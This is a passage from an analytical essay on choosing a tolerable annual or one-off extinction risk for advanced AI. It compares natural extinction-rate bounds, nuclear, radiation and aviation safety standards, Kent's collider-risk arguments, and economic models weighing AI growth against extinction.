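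Some physicists objected to multiplying the bound by the world's population. Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's panel on the subject, called it "absurd". His view is appealing because 2 × 10^-8 is roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, which few people worry about.

Kent answered with two standard principles. The first is that risking a loss is at least as bad as suffering the average loss for certain, which is why people buy insurance. The second is that the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as the death of one. Together they imply that a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing 6 billion people, the population at the time, is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. Kent was confident that RHIC would never have been approved if it were certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would accept at most about ten deaths from the experiment.

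By that standard, even the strictest row of the table is not negligible. The annual risk would have to be under about 1.2 × 10^-10 for the average to fall below one death a year. However, Kent distinguished negligible risk from acceptable risk. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and governments permit it for its benefits. A supporter of AI could argue for a higher figure than physicists could for a collider, but that argument would rely on the benefits of AI rather than a comparison with asteroids.

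Expected deaths are an incomplete measure of a risk. Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, accepts that current methods of quantified risk assessment are inadequate, and reports the complaint that they miss features such as "societal concern". For extinction, the obvious omissions are reasons to set a stricter limit on tolerable risk. The table leaves out the loss of human culture and all future generations, and it counts only the outcome in which everyone dies. A technology that could kill everyone could probably also kill a large part of humanity, and that outcome might well be more likely.

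The opposite worry is that multiplying by such a large number would prohibit nearly everything. If any tiny probability of a vast disaster counts, someone can block a project by describing a bad enough outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He grants that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable concern, but considers it irrelevant to AI at present because the claimed probabilities "are very far from tiny". That answers the objection if the risk is 10%, but it does not help anyone choose between limits of 10^-8 and 10^-15, where the probabilities are tiny and there is no record to check them against.

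The weakness of upper bounds matters much less if the natural rate serves only as a ceiling. A regulator can use the bound of 1 in 14,000 per year to reject a system, because any higher risk is almost certainly above the true natural rate, but cannot use it to approve one, because a lower risk could still be many times the natural rate. Evan Hubinger's estimate of AI risk, at over 1% per year, is about 150 times this bound, which is the loosest. Someone who accepts his estimate can therefore conclude that AI is more dangerous than nature without choosing between estimates of the natural rate.

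### Future generations

The table also treats human extinction as no worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. Kent thought this left out most of the loss. He saw no good reason to value an unknown person in the future less than an unknown person today, and noted that British radiation guidelines already gave future people at least equal protection.

His calculation is deliberately crude. He assumes that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting another billion years, that the population stays near 10 billion and that each person lives for 100 years. Extinction today would then prevent:

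10^10 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^17 lives

This is 10^7 times the number of people alive, so each figure in the last column of the table rises by about the same factor. A risk of 10^-9 per year then means an expected loss of about 80 million lives a year instead of eight. Kent acknowledged that the calculation could be disputed, including over who suffers the loss when people never come to exist. He suggested that readers test their view by asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the survivors could live on an otherwise healthy planet. Anyone who answers no has little reason to accept the factor of 10^7.

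The factor also depends on the natural extinction rate. If the total extinction rate is μ per year, humanity's expected survival is 1/μ years, so a future of a billion years requires a rate of about 10^-9 per year. Ord's estimate for natural causes is about a thousand times higher. If that rate never fell, humanity could expect about a million more years, and Kent's multiplier would fall from 10^7 to 10^4. The multiplier stays at 10^7 only if people learn to prevent most natural extinctions, as they are starting to do with asteroids, and keep their own technologies just as safe.

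If the natural extinction rate is a constant μ per year, humanity's expected future under natural risk alone is 1/μ years. If AI adds a risk equal to μ for one year, humanity loses an average of μ × 1/μ, or one year of its future, whatever the value of μ. If AI adds one hundredth of the natural rate for a year, the average loss is under four days. At today's population, one year of the future is equivalent to about 82 million hundred-year lives.

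This gives supporters a reason to measure AI risk against the natural rate, because a species with a short expected future has less to lose from a given risk. But the argument is also a strong objection to setting the limit at the natural rate, and it gets stronger if natural hazards are avoidable. Suppose that people eventually reduce the total risk enough to survive for a billion years. An AI risk of 10^-8 today would then reduce the expected future by ten years for each year it lasted, even though it is only 1% of Ord's natural rate. A limit set at the natural rate would still correctly rule out any higher risk, but it would be far too high to be much use.

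### Many technologies, one natural rate

Another problem is that the risks add up. If every new technology may add one natural rate, μ, then the yearly risk after n technologies is (n + 1)μ, which has no limit, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own product was no more dangerous than nature. With Ord's estimate of 1 in a million per year for μ, ten such technologies would cut humanity's expected survival from a million years to about 91,000, and a hundred would cut it to about 9,900.

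The problem is much worse if man-made dangers count towards the limit, because each accepted technology then raises the allowance for the next. If each new technology may be as dangerous as everything before it combined, the total risk doubles every time. Twenty doublings would multiply Ord's natural rate by about a million, and humanity could then expect to last roughly a year.

With a much smaller allowance of 10^-8 per year, it would take a hundred separate risks to add up to Ord's natural rate. That may be adequate if all of AI counts as one technology, but if a hundred AI systems each had their own allowance, AI alone could reach that rate. Treating the natural rate as a ceiling for each system doesn't help either, since every system could stay below it while their combined risk far exceeded it.

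The remedy is to cap the total risk and divide it among its sources, as railway engineers do with their baseline death rate. To do this for extinction, someone would have to guess how many dangerous technologies are still to come, and an authority that does not currently exist would have to hold companies and governments to their shares.

Existing technologies may also have used up the whole allowance already. Ord puts the risk by 2100 from everything except AI at nearly 7%. That figure covers more than extinction, but unless it overstates the extinction risk several hundred times over, none of an allowance equal to the natural rate remains. If Ord is even roughly right, a cap on total man-made risk would leave no allowance for AI, unless AI reduced other dangers by more than it added.

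## The case for setting the limit from safety standards or from benefits

People who reject the natural extinction rate as a ceiling still need another way to set a limit. Some would start from the limits that regulators already set for waste sites, reactors and aircraft, and adjust them for a disaster that kills everyone. Others would weigh the extinction risk from advanced AI against its benefits. Scaling from safety standards mostly gives limits far below the rate of large asteroid impacts, while weighing benefits can give limits far above any plausible natural extinction rate.

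### Scaling up from radiation policy

Kent started from British rules for the disposal of solid nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm to health from a disposal site to stay below 10^-5, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it fell below 10^-6. It set a separate limit of 10^-6 per year for unlikely natural events that could expose people to dangerous doses. These figures apply to the "critical group", the people whose homes or habits put them most at risk, who typically number between a few and a few hundred. Kent judged that an accident of this kind would usually kill fewer than ten people, and took five as typical.

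His limit for extinction follows in three steps:

1. Policy does not accept a risk above 10^-6 per year of killing about five people.
2. Extinction would kill 6 billion people, the population when Kent was writing, which is 1.2 billion times as many.
3. The permitted probability must therefore be at least 1.2 billion times lower. Dividing 10^-6 by 1.2 × 10^9 gives about 8 × 10^-16, which Kent rounded to 10^-15 per year.

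He wanted the risk to be far below this figure, since people may reasonably be more averse to one enormous loss than to many small ones. He estimated that counting future generations multiplies the loss by another 10^7, which lowers the limit to 10^-22 per year.

Almost all of the strictness of Kent's limit comes from multiplying by the number of people. The waste rules protect individuals by keeping the yearly risk small for anyone living near a site. Extinction at a rate of 10^-6 per year would give each person a one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying from it, which a limit on individual risk alone would permit. Kent's limit is a billion times lower because he treats the rule as a cap on expected deaths. His reading suits extinction better, since a rule for individuals allows the same probability of killing everyone as of killing one person. But it goes beyond what the board wrote, and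 other official standards give quite different results when scaled the same way.

### Reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked for decades on how safe a reactor must be. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), nobody had a method for calculating the risk from a commercial reactor until 1975, but regulators had already begun to propose limits. In 1973, government staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In 1976, the NRC's advisory committee proposed the same frequency for an accident about as deadly as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

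The main figure in use today is 10^-4 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core, which the NRC treats as a subsidiary goal. For a large early release of radioactive material, EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives an objective of 10^-5 per year. The NRC's policy statement also proposed 10^-6 per reactor-year for any large release, but only for further study, and NRC staff had difficulty turning it into a guideline (NRC, 1998).

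In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan say American nuclear operators must show that they meet levels of 10^-4 for core damage and 10^-6 for a large release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been less strict, and told its staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. France uses 10^-5 for core damage, while Britain relies less on fixed numbers and requires operators to reduce risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

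Core damage and radioactive releases may kill nobody, so these figures cannot be scaled directly to extinction. A 1980 proposal by the NRC's advisory committee is easier to scale because it counted deaths. The committee noted that pollution from a coal plant generating 10^10 kilowatt-hours, roughly a large reactor's annual output, would kill between 10 and 200 people. For a nuclear plant generating the same amount, it proposed upper limits of 10 delayed deaths from cancer and two early deaths. It also gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2. Used as an exponent, this makes an accident that kills N people count as N^1.2 deaths.

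Under this weighting, the extinction of 8.2 billion people counts as about 7.9 × 10^11 equivalent deaths. A limit of two equivalent deaths a year then allows an extinction risk of about 2.5 × 10^-12 per year. That is 2,500 times looser than Kent's limit, even though the committee gave extra weight to large accidents and Kent did not. It is looser because the committee was willing to accept a few deaths a year in return for electricity, while Kent started from a waste rule that allowed an average of five deaths in a million years.

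The NRC's health objectives also resemble the argument from existing risk. In its 1986 policy statement, the commission said that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby people's existing risk of death from accidents or from cancer. The same fraction of Toby Ord's estimate for natural extinction would be 10^-9 per year, which happens to match the asteroid test. People who prefer nuclear standards to natural yardsticks may therefore be choosing a stricter comparison with background risk, though much of the background risk in the nuclear standard is man-made.

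The American guidance for aircraft, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), relates the permitted probability of a failure to the severity of its effects. The standard figure for catastrophic failures is 10^-9 per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once per billion flight hours. European regulators plan to use the same figure for electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities.

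This 10^-9 is the same number as in the asteroid test, but it is per hour and covers only one kind of failure. Over a year of continuous flight, the risk adds up to almost 10^-5, or nearly 10^-3 for all 100 kinds together. If 25,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year with 150 people on board and only just met the overall objective, there would be seven or eight accidents a year, killing about 1,100 people. An extinction risk with the same expected deaths would be 1.4 × 10^-7 per year. Scaling from a single aircraft instead gives a limit 25,000 times lower. Anyone who uses aviation as a model for AI has to decide whether the limit applies to each system or to the whole industry.

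The FAA sometimes requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability. It does this for emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment because it found that too many circumstances could lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the odds.

### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere, a figure that came from neither a safety standard nor a natural hazard. Kent thinks Compton probably did give this figure to the novelist Pearl Buck, because he apparently never corrected her article. He had good reason to correct any misunderstanding, since the article made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future.

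In the Los Alamos study, Emil Konopinski and two colleagues admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Hans Bethe, however, regarded the study as definitive. He suspected that Compton had invented his figure of three in a million, and thought it "far, far too large" because the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise.

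The number still helps show what risk Compton was prepared to accept. He gave it as an estimate of the real risk, unlike the upper bounds in the collider debate. A risk of three in a million was 3 billion times Kent's yearly limit and, with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent infers that Compton thought this was about the most risk that the wartime effort to build the bomb could justify. That is a judgement about benefits, although nobody seems to have done the calculation. The magazine's readers in 1959 do not appear to have objected.

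Kent partly accepted the complaint that his limits ignore benefits. RHIC would advance basic science, and it had some chance of leading to a discovery that saved many future lives. Even a small chance could be much larger than 10^-15, so including it could loosen the limit considerably. An unforeseen discovery could also do great harm, and including that possibility could tighten the limit.

### Weighing extinction against growth

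Economists have tried to make this kind of judgement explicit for AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries an extinction risk δ. After T years the probability of survival is e^(-δT), and consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Society chooses T to maximise

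e^(-δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u is the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from their consumption. Death counts as zero.

The best choice depends on how many years of consumption a year of life is worth. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. Society should keep the AI running until the ratio reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that threshold is 10. With a 2% risk, it is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should switch the AI off immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

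How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total extinction risk is 33%. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and society stops after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a total risk of 4%.

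People in poorer countries would accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, that person would want to keep running an AI that the average American would want to stop. Extinction would kill both of them, so a worldwide limit based on benefits has to favour one person's judgement over the other's.

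Jones's second model is closer to a decision about whether to build a dangerous system at all. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, but introducing it carries a one-time risk that everyone dies. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total discounted utility without AI and U₁ is the total if AI arrives safely. Jones also considered an AI that delivered infinite consumption immediately, and one that halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years.

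| Curvature of utility, γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth is worth a risk of only 7.1% because utility is already 6 today and can't rise above 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at its present level forever, people should accept at most a one in seven risk to reach that ceiling. But ordinary growth will raise utility towards the ceiling anyway, which on Jones's assumptions halves the value of reaching it at once, and so halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

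Longer lives have a much bigger effect because the ceiling does not apply to them. Jones gives an example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life doubles the number of people alive at any time, so someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50% chance of extinction for that. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the method. The method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse.

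Discounting also affects the acceptable risk, but the direction depends on the benefit. If AI only raises consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk because there is more to lose. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction in discounting raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%.

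### A stricter model and its scale

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached much lower figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, a benevolent planner adds up utility over all future years, weighting each year by the probability that humanity is still alive and by a discount factor. Consumption grows 1.75% a year without transformative AI and, in their baseline, 30% a year with it if humanity survives. They discount the future at 3% a year and set the curvature of utility at 1.5, a value they consider realistic.

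On these assumptions, the planner accepts a single immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would build it only if extinction came at least 196 years later. Growiec and Prettner also consider a yearly risk that rises towards a maximum as the AI economy grows. The planner would accept a maximum of up to about 9 × 10^-5, or 1 in 11,000 per year, which is slightly above the loosest upper bound on the natural extinction rate.

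These results depend heavily on curvature. The acceptable one-off risk is 45% at a curvature of 1 and about 1 in 87,000 at a curvature of 2. The assumed growth rate matters far less, since reducing it from 30% to 5% lowers the baseline limit only from 0.28% to 0.11%.

The 0.28% limit also depends on the scale used for consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a utility curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of 6. People in the model are so close to maximum utility that AI can add almost nothing to it. Using Jones's figure with everything else unchanged raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The baseline therefore only weakly supports a strict limit, even if one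 accepts the rest of the model.

Natural extinction risk barely affects these calculations. A constant natural risk adds to the discount rate, so Ord's estimate would raise that rate from 3% to 3.0001%. A planner of this kind could leave the natural rate out and would not use it as a ceiling.

Both models compare building AI with not building it, which makes their results look more permissive than they are. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that AI would be built and asked what society should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual economic output per person. In his baseline, the extinction risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Society should then spend 15.8% of its output on reducing the risk for ten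 years, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

A 1% risk justifies enormous spending here, even though risks of up to 4.9% were acceptable in Jones's earlier model. Both results can hold because a gamble can be better than having no AI and still be unacceptable when a safer version is affordable. British nuclear regulators apply the same principle when they require operators to keep reducing risk as long as the cost is reasonable. Even at 10^-8 per year, the limit that Stuart Russell favours, expected deaths are 82 a year. If preventing each death is valued at $10 million, it would be worth paying up to $820 million a year to remove the remaining risk.

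Waiting is another way to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), developers draw on the same computing power to advance AI and to build safety knowledge. Because nobody in the model knows how productive safety research will be, a ceiling on risk leaves AI's arrival date uncertain, while a deadline leaves the risk uncertain.

### The limits compared

The table puts the results in order from strictest to most permissive. Limits marked "once" apply to a single decision.

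| Method | Highest extinction risk allowed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Kent: radiation policy, counting future generations | 10^-22 | Per year |
| Kent: radiation policy, people now alive | 10^-15 | Per year |
| 1980 US reactor proposal, scaled by deaths | 2.5 × 10^-12 | Per year |
| Asteroid test | 10^-9 | Per year |
| Russell's figure | 10^-8 | Per year |
| Airliner objective, scaled from the world fleet | 1.4 × 10^-7 | Per year |
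| Ord's estimate of natural risk | 10^-6 | Per year |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 × 10^-6 | Once |
| Upper bounds on natural risk | 1.1 × 10^-6 to 7 × 10^-5 | Per year |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*: baseline | 0.28% | Once |
| Jones: 10% growth, γ of 3 or 2 | 1.9% to 4.9% | Once |
| Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate, γ of 3 or 2 | 26.5% to 29% | Once |
| Jones: 10% growth, γ of 1.01 | 35% | Once |

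The limits span more than 21 orders of magnitude, and little of that range comes from some being yearly risks and others one-off risks. Spread over a century, the 0.28% baseline is still about 3 × 10^-5 per year.

Scaling harm by the number of deaths explains much more, including the factor of a billion between the 10^-6 in the British waste rules and Kent's 10^-15. Giving large disasters extra weight would tighten the limit further. With the American committee's exponent of 1.2, Kent's starting point would give about 10^-17.

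The factor of 10^7 between Kent's two limits comes from counting future people, whose lives he does not discount. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a 3% discount rate, which gives wellbeing a century from now only 5% of its present weight and wellbeing beyond a few centuries almost none. A planner who shared Kent's view of future people could not use that rate.

The expected benefits make the largest difference to where the limit falls. If each life is valued at $10 million, a yearly extinction risk of 10^-15 costs the whole world about $82 a year. A one-off risk of 4.9% costs each person $490,000, and it is acceptable in Jones's model because each person expects to gain at least that much from faster growth. If the gains went mainly to a few countries or companies, most people would be taking the same risk for much less benefit.

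The natural figures do not depend on how many people would die or what anyone would gain, so although they fall in the middle of the table, they are not a compromise between the other methods. If the world's population doubled, for example, Kent's limit would halve but the asteroid test would not change.

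## How far humanity's survival so far limits the natural extinction rate

A limit on AI catastrophe risk based on the natural extinction rate, μ, is only as reliable as the estimate of μ. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived upper bounds on μ from humanity's survival so far, using a calculation only a few lines long.

### From survival to a bound

The survival formula, e^(-μt), has to work backwards here, because people know the survival time, t, but not the rate. For each possible rate, it gives the probability that humanity would have lasted as long as it has. For 200,000 years, the results are:

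| Natural extinction rate, μ | μt | Probability of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 per year | 40 | 4 × 10^-18 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.002 | 99.8% |

Humanity's survival so far is strong evidence against high extinction rates, but it barely helps distinguish between low ones. At a rate of 1 in 5,000 per year, surviving this long would be about as likely as tossing 58 heads in a row, which rules that rate out. The bottom two rows, Toby Ord's estimate for all natural causes and the rate of 10 km asteroid impacts, differ by a factor of a hundred, yet survival is nearly as probable under one as under the other.

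Snyder-Beattie and colleagues decided where "too high" begins by relative likelihood, r, with a reference rate, μ₀, of 10^-8 per year:

r = e^(-μt) ÷ e^(-μ₀t)

Taking logarithms and solving for μ gives:

μ = ln(1/r) ÷ t + μ₀

The last term is so small that it hardly matters. The value of ln(1/r) is 2.3 for a relative likelihood of 0.1, 4.6 for 0.01 and 13.8 for one in a million. Dividing 2.3 by 200,000 years gives 1.15 × 10^-5 per year, or 1 in 87,000. Dividing 13.8 by 200,000 gives 6.9 × 10^-5, or 1 in 14,000. The same sum for longer track records produces the rest of their table:

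| Starting point | Track record, t | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | r = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 years | 1.2 × 10^-5 (1 in 87,000) | 2.3 × 10^-5 (1 in 43,000) | 6.9 × 10^-5 (1 in 14,000) |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 years | 7.3 × 10^-6 (1 in 137,000) | 1.5 × 10^-5 (1 in 68,000) | 4.4 × 10^-5 (1 in 23,000) |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 3.9 × 10^-6 (1 in 255,000) | 7.8 × 10^-6 (1 in 128,000) | 2.4 × 10^-5 (1 in 43,000) |
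| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1.2 × 10^-6 (1 in 870,000) | 2.3 × 10^-6 (1 in 430,000) | 6.9 × 10^-6 (1 in 140,000) |

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the relative likelihood, moving the threshold from 1 in 10 to one in a million raises the bound only sixfold, even though the standard is 100,000 times stricter. The length of humanity's track record matters more, since a record ten times as long lowers the bound tenfold.

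### From likelihood to probability

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the yearly probability of natural extinction as "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000. Strictly, a relative likelihood alone cannot support that wording, because it compares how well two rates explain humanity's survival, not how probable either rate is. Calculating how probable the rates are with Bayes' theorem also requires a prior, which is the probability assigned to each rate before considering the evidence. For any two rates, the posterior odds (the odds after considering the evidence) are the prior odds multiplied by the relative likelihood.

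Suppose someone initially thought an annual extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 was just as probable as the reference rate of 1 in 100 million. After learning that humanity has survived for 200,000 years, they should put the odds of the higher rate at 1 in a million. Someone who initially thought the higher rate was a thousand times more probable should put those odds at 1 in 1,000.

The simplest prior for the annual extinction rate μ is flat, treating all values as equally probable. After t years of survival, the posterior probability density is t × e^(-μt), with a mean of 1/t. For 200,000 years, the mean is 5 × 10^-6, or 1 in 200,000 per year. The probability that the true rate exceeds μ is e^(-μt), which is 5% at 1 in 67,000 per year (the 95% limit) and one in a million at 1 in 14,000 per year. With a flat prior, it is therefore fair to call a rate below 1 in 14,000 "almost guaranteed".

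But a flat prior favors high rates. If all rates between zero and 1 in 10,000 are equally probable, 90% of the probability lies above 1 in 100,000 and only 1% lies below 1 in a million. Someone with no idea of the order of magnitude would more naturally give each factor of ten the same weight, using a prior uniform in the logarithm of μ. This prior needs a floor, because otherwise the range near zero would have infinite weight. With the floor at 10^-8 per year, the posterior density is proportional to e^(-μt)/μ, and the mean falls to 8.8 × 10^-7 per year, or about 1 in 1.1 million.

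| Prior, with 200,000 years of survival | Mean rate per year | 95% limit | Probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in μ | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | one in a million |
| Uniform in log μ, above 10^-8 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 230,000 | about 1 in 80 million |

Both rows use the same evidence, but their means differ by a factor of nearly six. Lowering the floor to 10^-10 would reduce the second mean further, to about 1 in 2 million, and humanity's survival provides no reason to prefer either floor. Any single best estimate of natural risk therefore depends heavily on the choice of prior. The loose upper bound is far more robust, because a rate above 1 in 14,000 is extremely improbable under either prior.

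### Gott's argument from past duration

The idea of estimating how long something will last from its age predates the 2019 paper. J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls that he had no special knowledge of East–West relations but saw no reason to think he had come at a special moment. He therefore gave the wall a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its life, which meant it would stand for another one-third to three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years after his visit.

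*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott 1993), published in *Nature*, named the general method for estimating how long something will last after the principle that observers should not assume they occupy a special place. The more cautious version assumes a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of a thing's lifetime. This excludes the first and last fortieths, so the future would be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a species 200,000 years old, that gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

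Gott's method gives a probability of t/(t + s) that something t years old will last at least another s years. For humanity, which is about 200,000 years old, the chance of extinction within the next century is then 100 in 200,100, or about 1 in 2,000. This is five times Ord's estimate for natural causes. A flat prior on μ starts from different assumptions but gives the same result. However, Gott was forecasting extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, so his result is not a natural extinction rate.

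*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports several tests of Gott's formula. On the day his *Nature* paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. Forty had since closed, all within the formula's 95% limits. For the 313 world leaders in power that day, the formula's predictions were right in 295 cases and wrong in 17, with one undecided.

These successes are less impressive than they look. The limits span a factor of more than 1,500, and if someone checks a large collection of things on an arbitrary day, about 95% of them should be in the middle 95% of their lifetimes. That doesn't make the formula a good guide to a particular case when people know more than its age. The physicist Carlton Caves proposed testing it on 24 dogs owned by members of his department. Gott expected it to succeed for at least 22 of them and was unsure about two puppies. But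 the formula gives a month-old puppy an even chance of dying within a month, which is implausibly high. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, concluded that the proposal contains "a grain of truth" but lacks the universal predictive power that Gott attributed to it.

Gott would not use his method at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see it begin. He also accepted that if someone knows a radioactive particle's decay rate, its age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. Likewise, a species with a constant extinction rate doesn't become safer as it ages. Its age matters only as evidence about that rate, which nobody knows.

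Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the core of Gott's argument with a story about a visitor who knows nothing about geysers. One geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for years. The visitor would be much more surprised to see the second one stop, so age seems to be some evidence of how long a thing will last, even without other data. The philosopher Elliott Sober disagreed. He thought that whether the present is a random moment in a thing's life is an empirical question, and that biologists without data on a species should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that data are not always available, and that Gott would defer to them when they are.

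Another objection, from Monton and Roush (2001) in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, is that Gott had no right to assume humanity will end. Gott's answer to this kind of objection is that if intelligent life from Earth lasted forever, nearly all its members would live when it was about as old as the universe, and people today would be a strange exception. This answer again assumes that the present is not special.

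In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2009), the philosopher Ronald Pisaturo examined where that assumption fails. He called Gott's arguments "flawed and contradictory" but found one of the conclusions plausible. He showed that this conclusion is equivalent to Laplace's rule of succession, under which n successes in n trials give the next trial a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). If each of humanity's 200,000 years of survival counts as a success, the chance of extinction next year is 1 in 200,002. This nearly equals the mean of 1 in 200,000 because Laplace's rule also starts from a flat prior. In *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong* (2011), he added that Gott's formula underestimates longevity, so its survival probabilities are better read as lower limits.

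In Pisaturo's main example, asteroids are the only serious danger to a species on another planet. If the yearly risk never changes, the present is equally likely to fall in any year of a long gap between impacts, as Gott assumed. If the species has just built an asteroid destroyer, however, its future risk is much lower than its past risk. A long wait until the next impact is then more likely than a long time since the last one, so the present is probably near the start of the gap. If the gap is a million years and the yearly risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, there is a 63% chance that the present is in the first tenth of the gap, compared with 10% under Gott's assumption. A dangerous new technology would instead raise the future risk, making the present more likely to be near the end.

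### Which track record counts

The 2019 bounds depend on when humanity began, and biologists could defend several dates. The oldest clearly modern human fossils that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used come from Ethiopia and were thought to be about 195,000 years old. A Moroccan fossil is about 315,000 years old, give or take 34,000, but its braincase may be more primitive than theirs.

In 2022 Céline Vidal and colleagues matched volcanic ash above one of the Ethiopian fossils to a known eruption, which dated the fossil to at least 233,000 years ago, with an uncertainty of 22,000 years. With this older date, the bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 become about 1 in 101,000 and 1 in 17,000.

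The split from Neanderthals has become harder to date. In 2025 Xiaobo Feng and colleagues published a digital reconstruction of a crushed, roughly million-year-old skull from Yunxian in China. From its shape, they argued that the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals had already separated by then. In 2026 Jean-Jacques Hublin and colleagues described jaws and other remains from Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, which they place close to the last common ancestor of the two groups, suggesting a later split. If the earlier date is right, the bounds for this starting point change from 1 in 255,000 and 1 in 43,000 in the 2019 table to 1 in 430,000 and 1 in 72,000.

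Genetic evidence also casts doubt on whether humanity had a single starting point. In 2025 the Cambridge geneticists Trevor Cousins, Aylwyn Scally and Richard Durbin inferred from the DNA of living people that modern humans descend from two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago. One contributed roughly 80% of the ancestry and the other 20%. If either population had died out during the more than a million years they were apart, the other could still have survived.

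None of these findings changes a bound by as much as a factor of two. Using the genus *Homo* instead of the species changes it by a factor of ten, and better fossils cannot settle which to use, because that depends on what counts as survival. The genus has lasted 2 million years even though Neanderthals, *Homo erectus* and others died out. If two branches of humans had lived side by side throughout, with independent risks, the genus would have survived if either branch did. The strictest bound would then loosen from 1 in 870,000 to about 1 in 670,000. With five branches, it would be about 1 in 520,000.

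This correction is modest, but it assumes that no new branches appeared. If new species kept splitting off, the genus could last for millions of years even though each species was short-lived. The long record is therefore good evidence about disasters that would have killed every kind of human at once, such as a very large asteroid impact. It is much weaker evidence about a disease or a change of climate that could wipe out one species but not its relatives. One could argue that only the wider disasters matter now, since *Homo sapiens* lives in more places than all earlier humans combined. The shorter record avoids the issue but gives a weaker bound.

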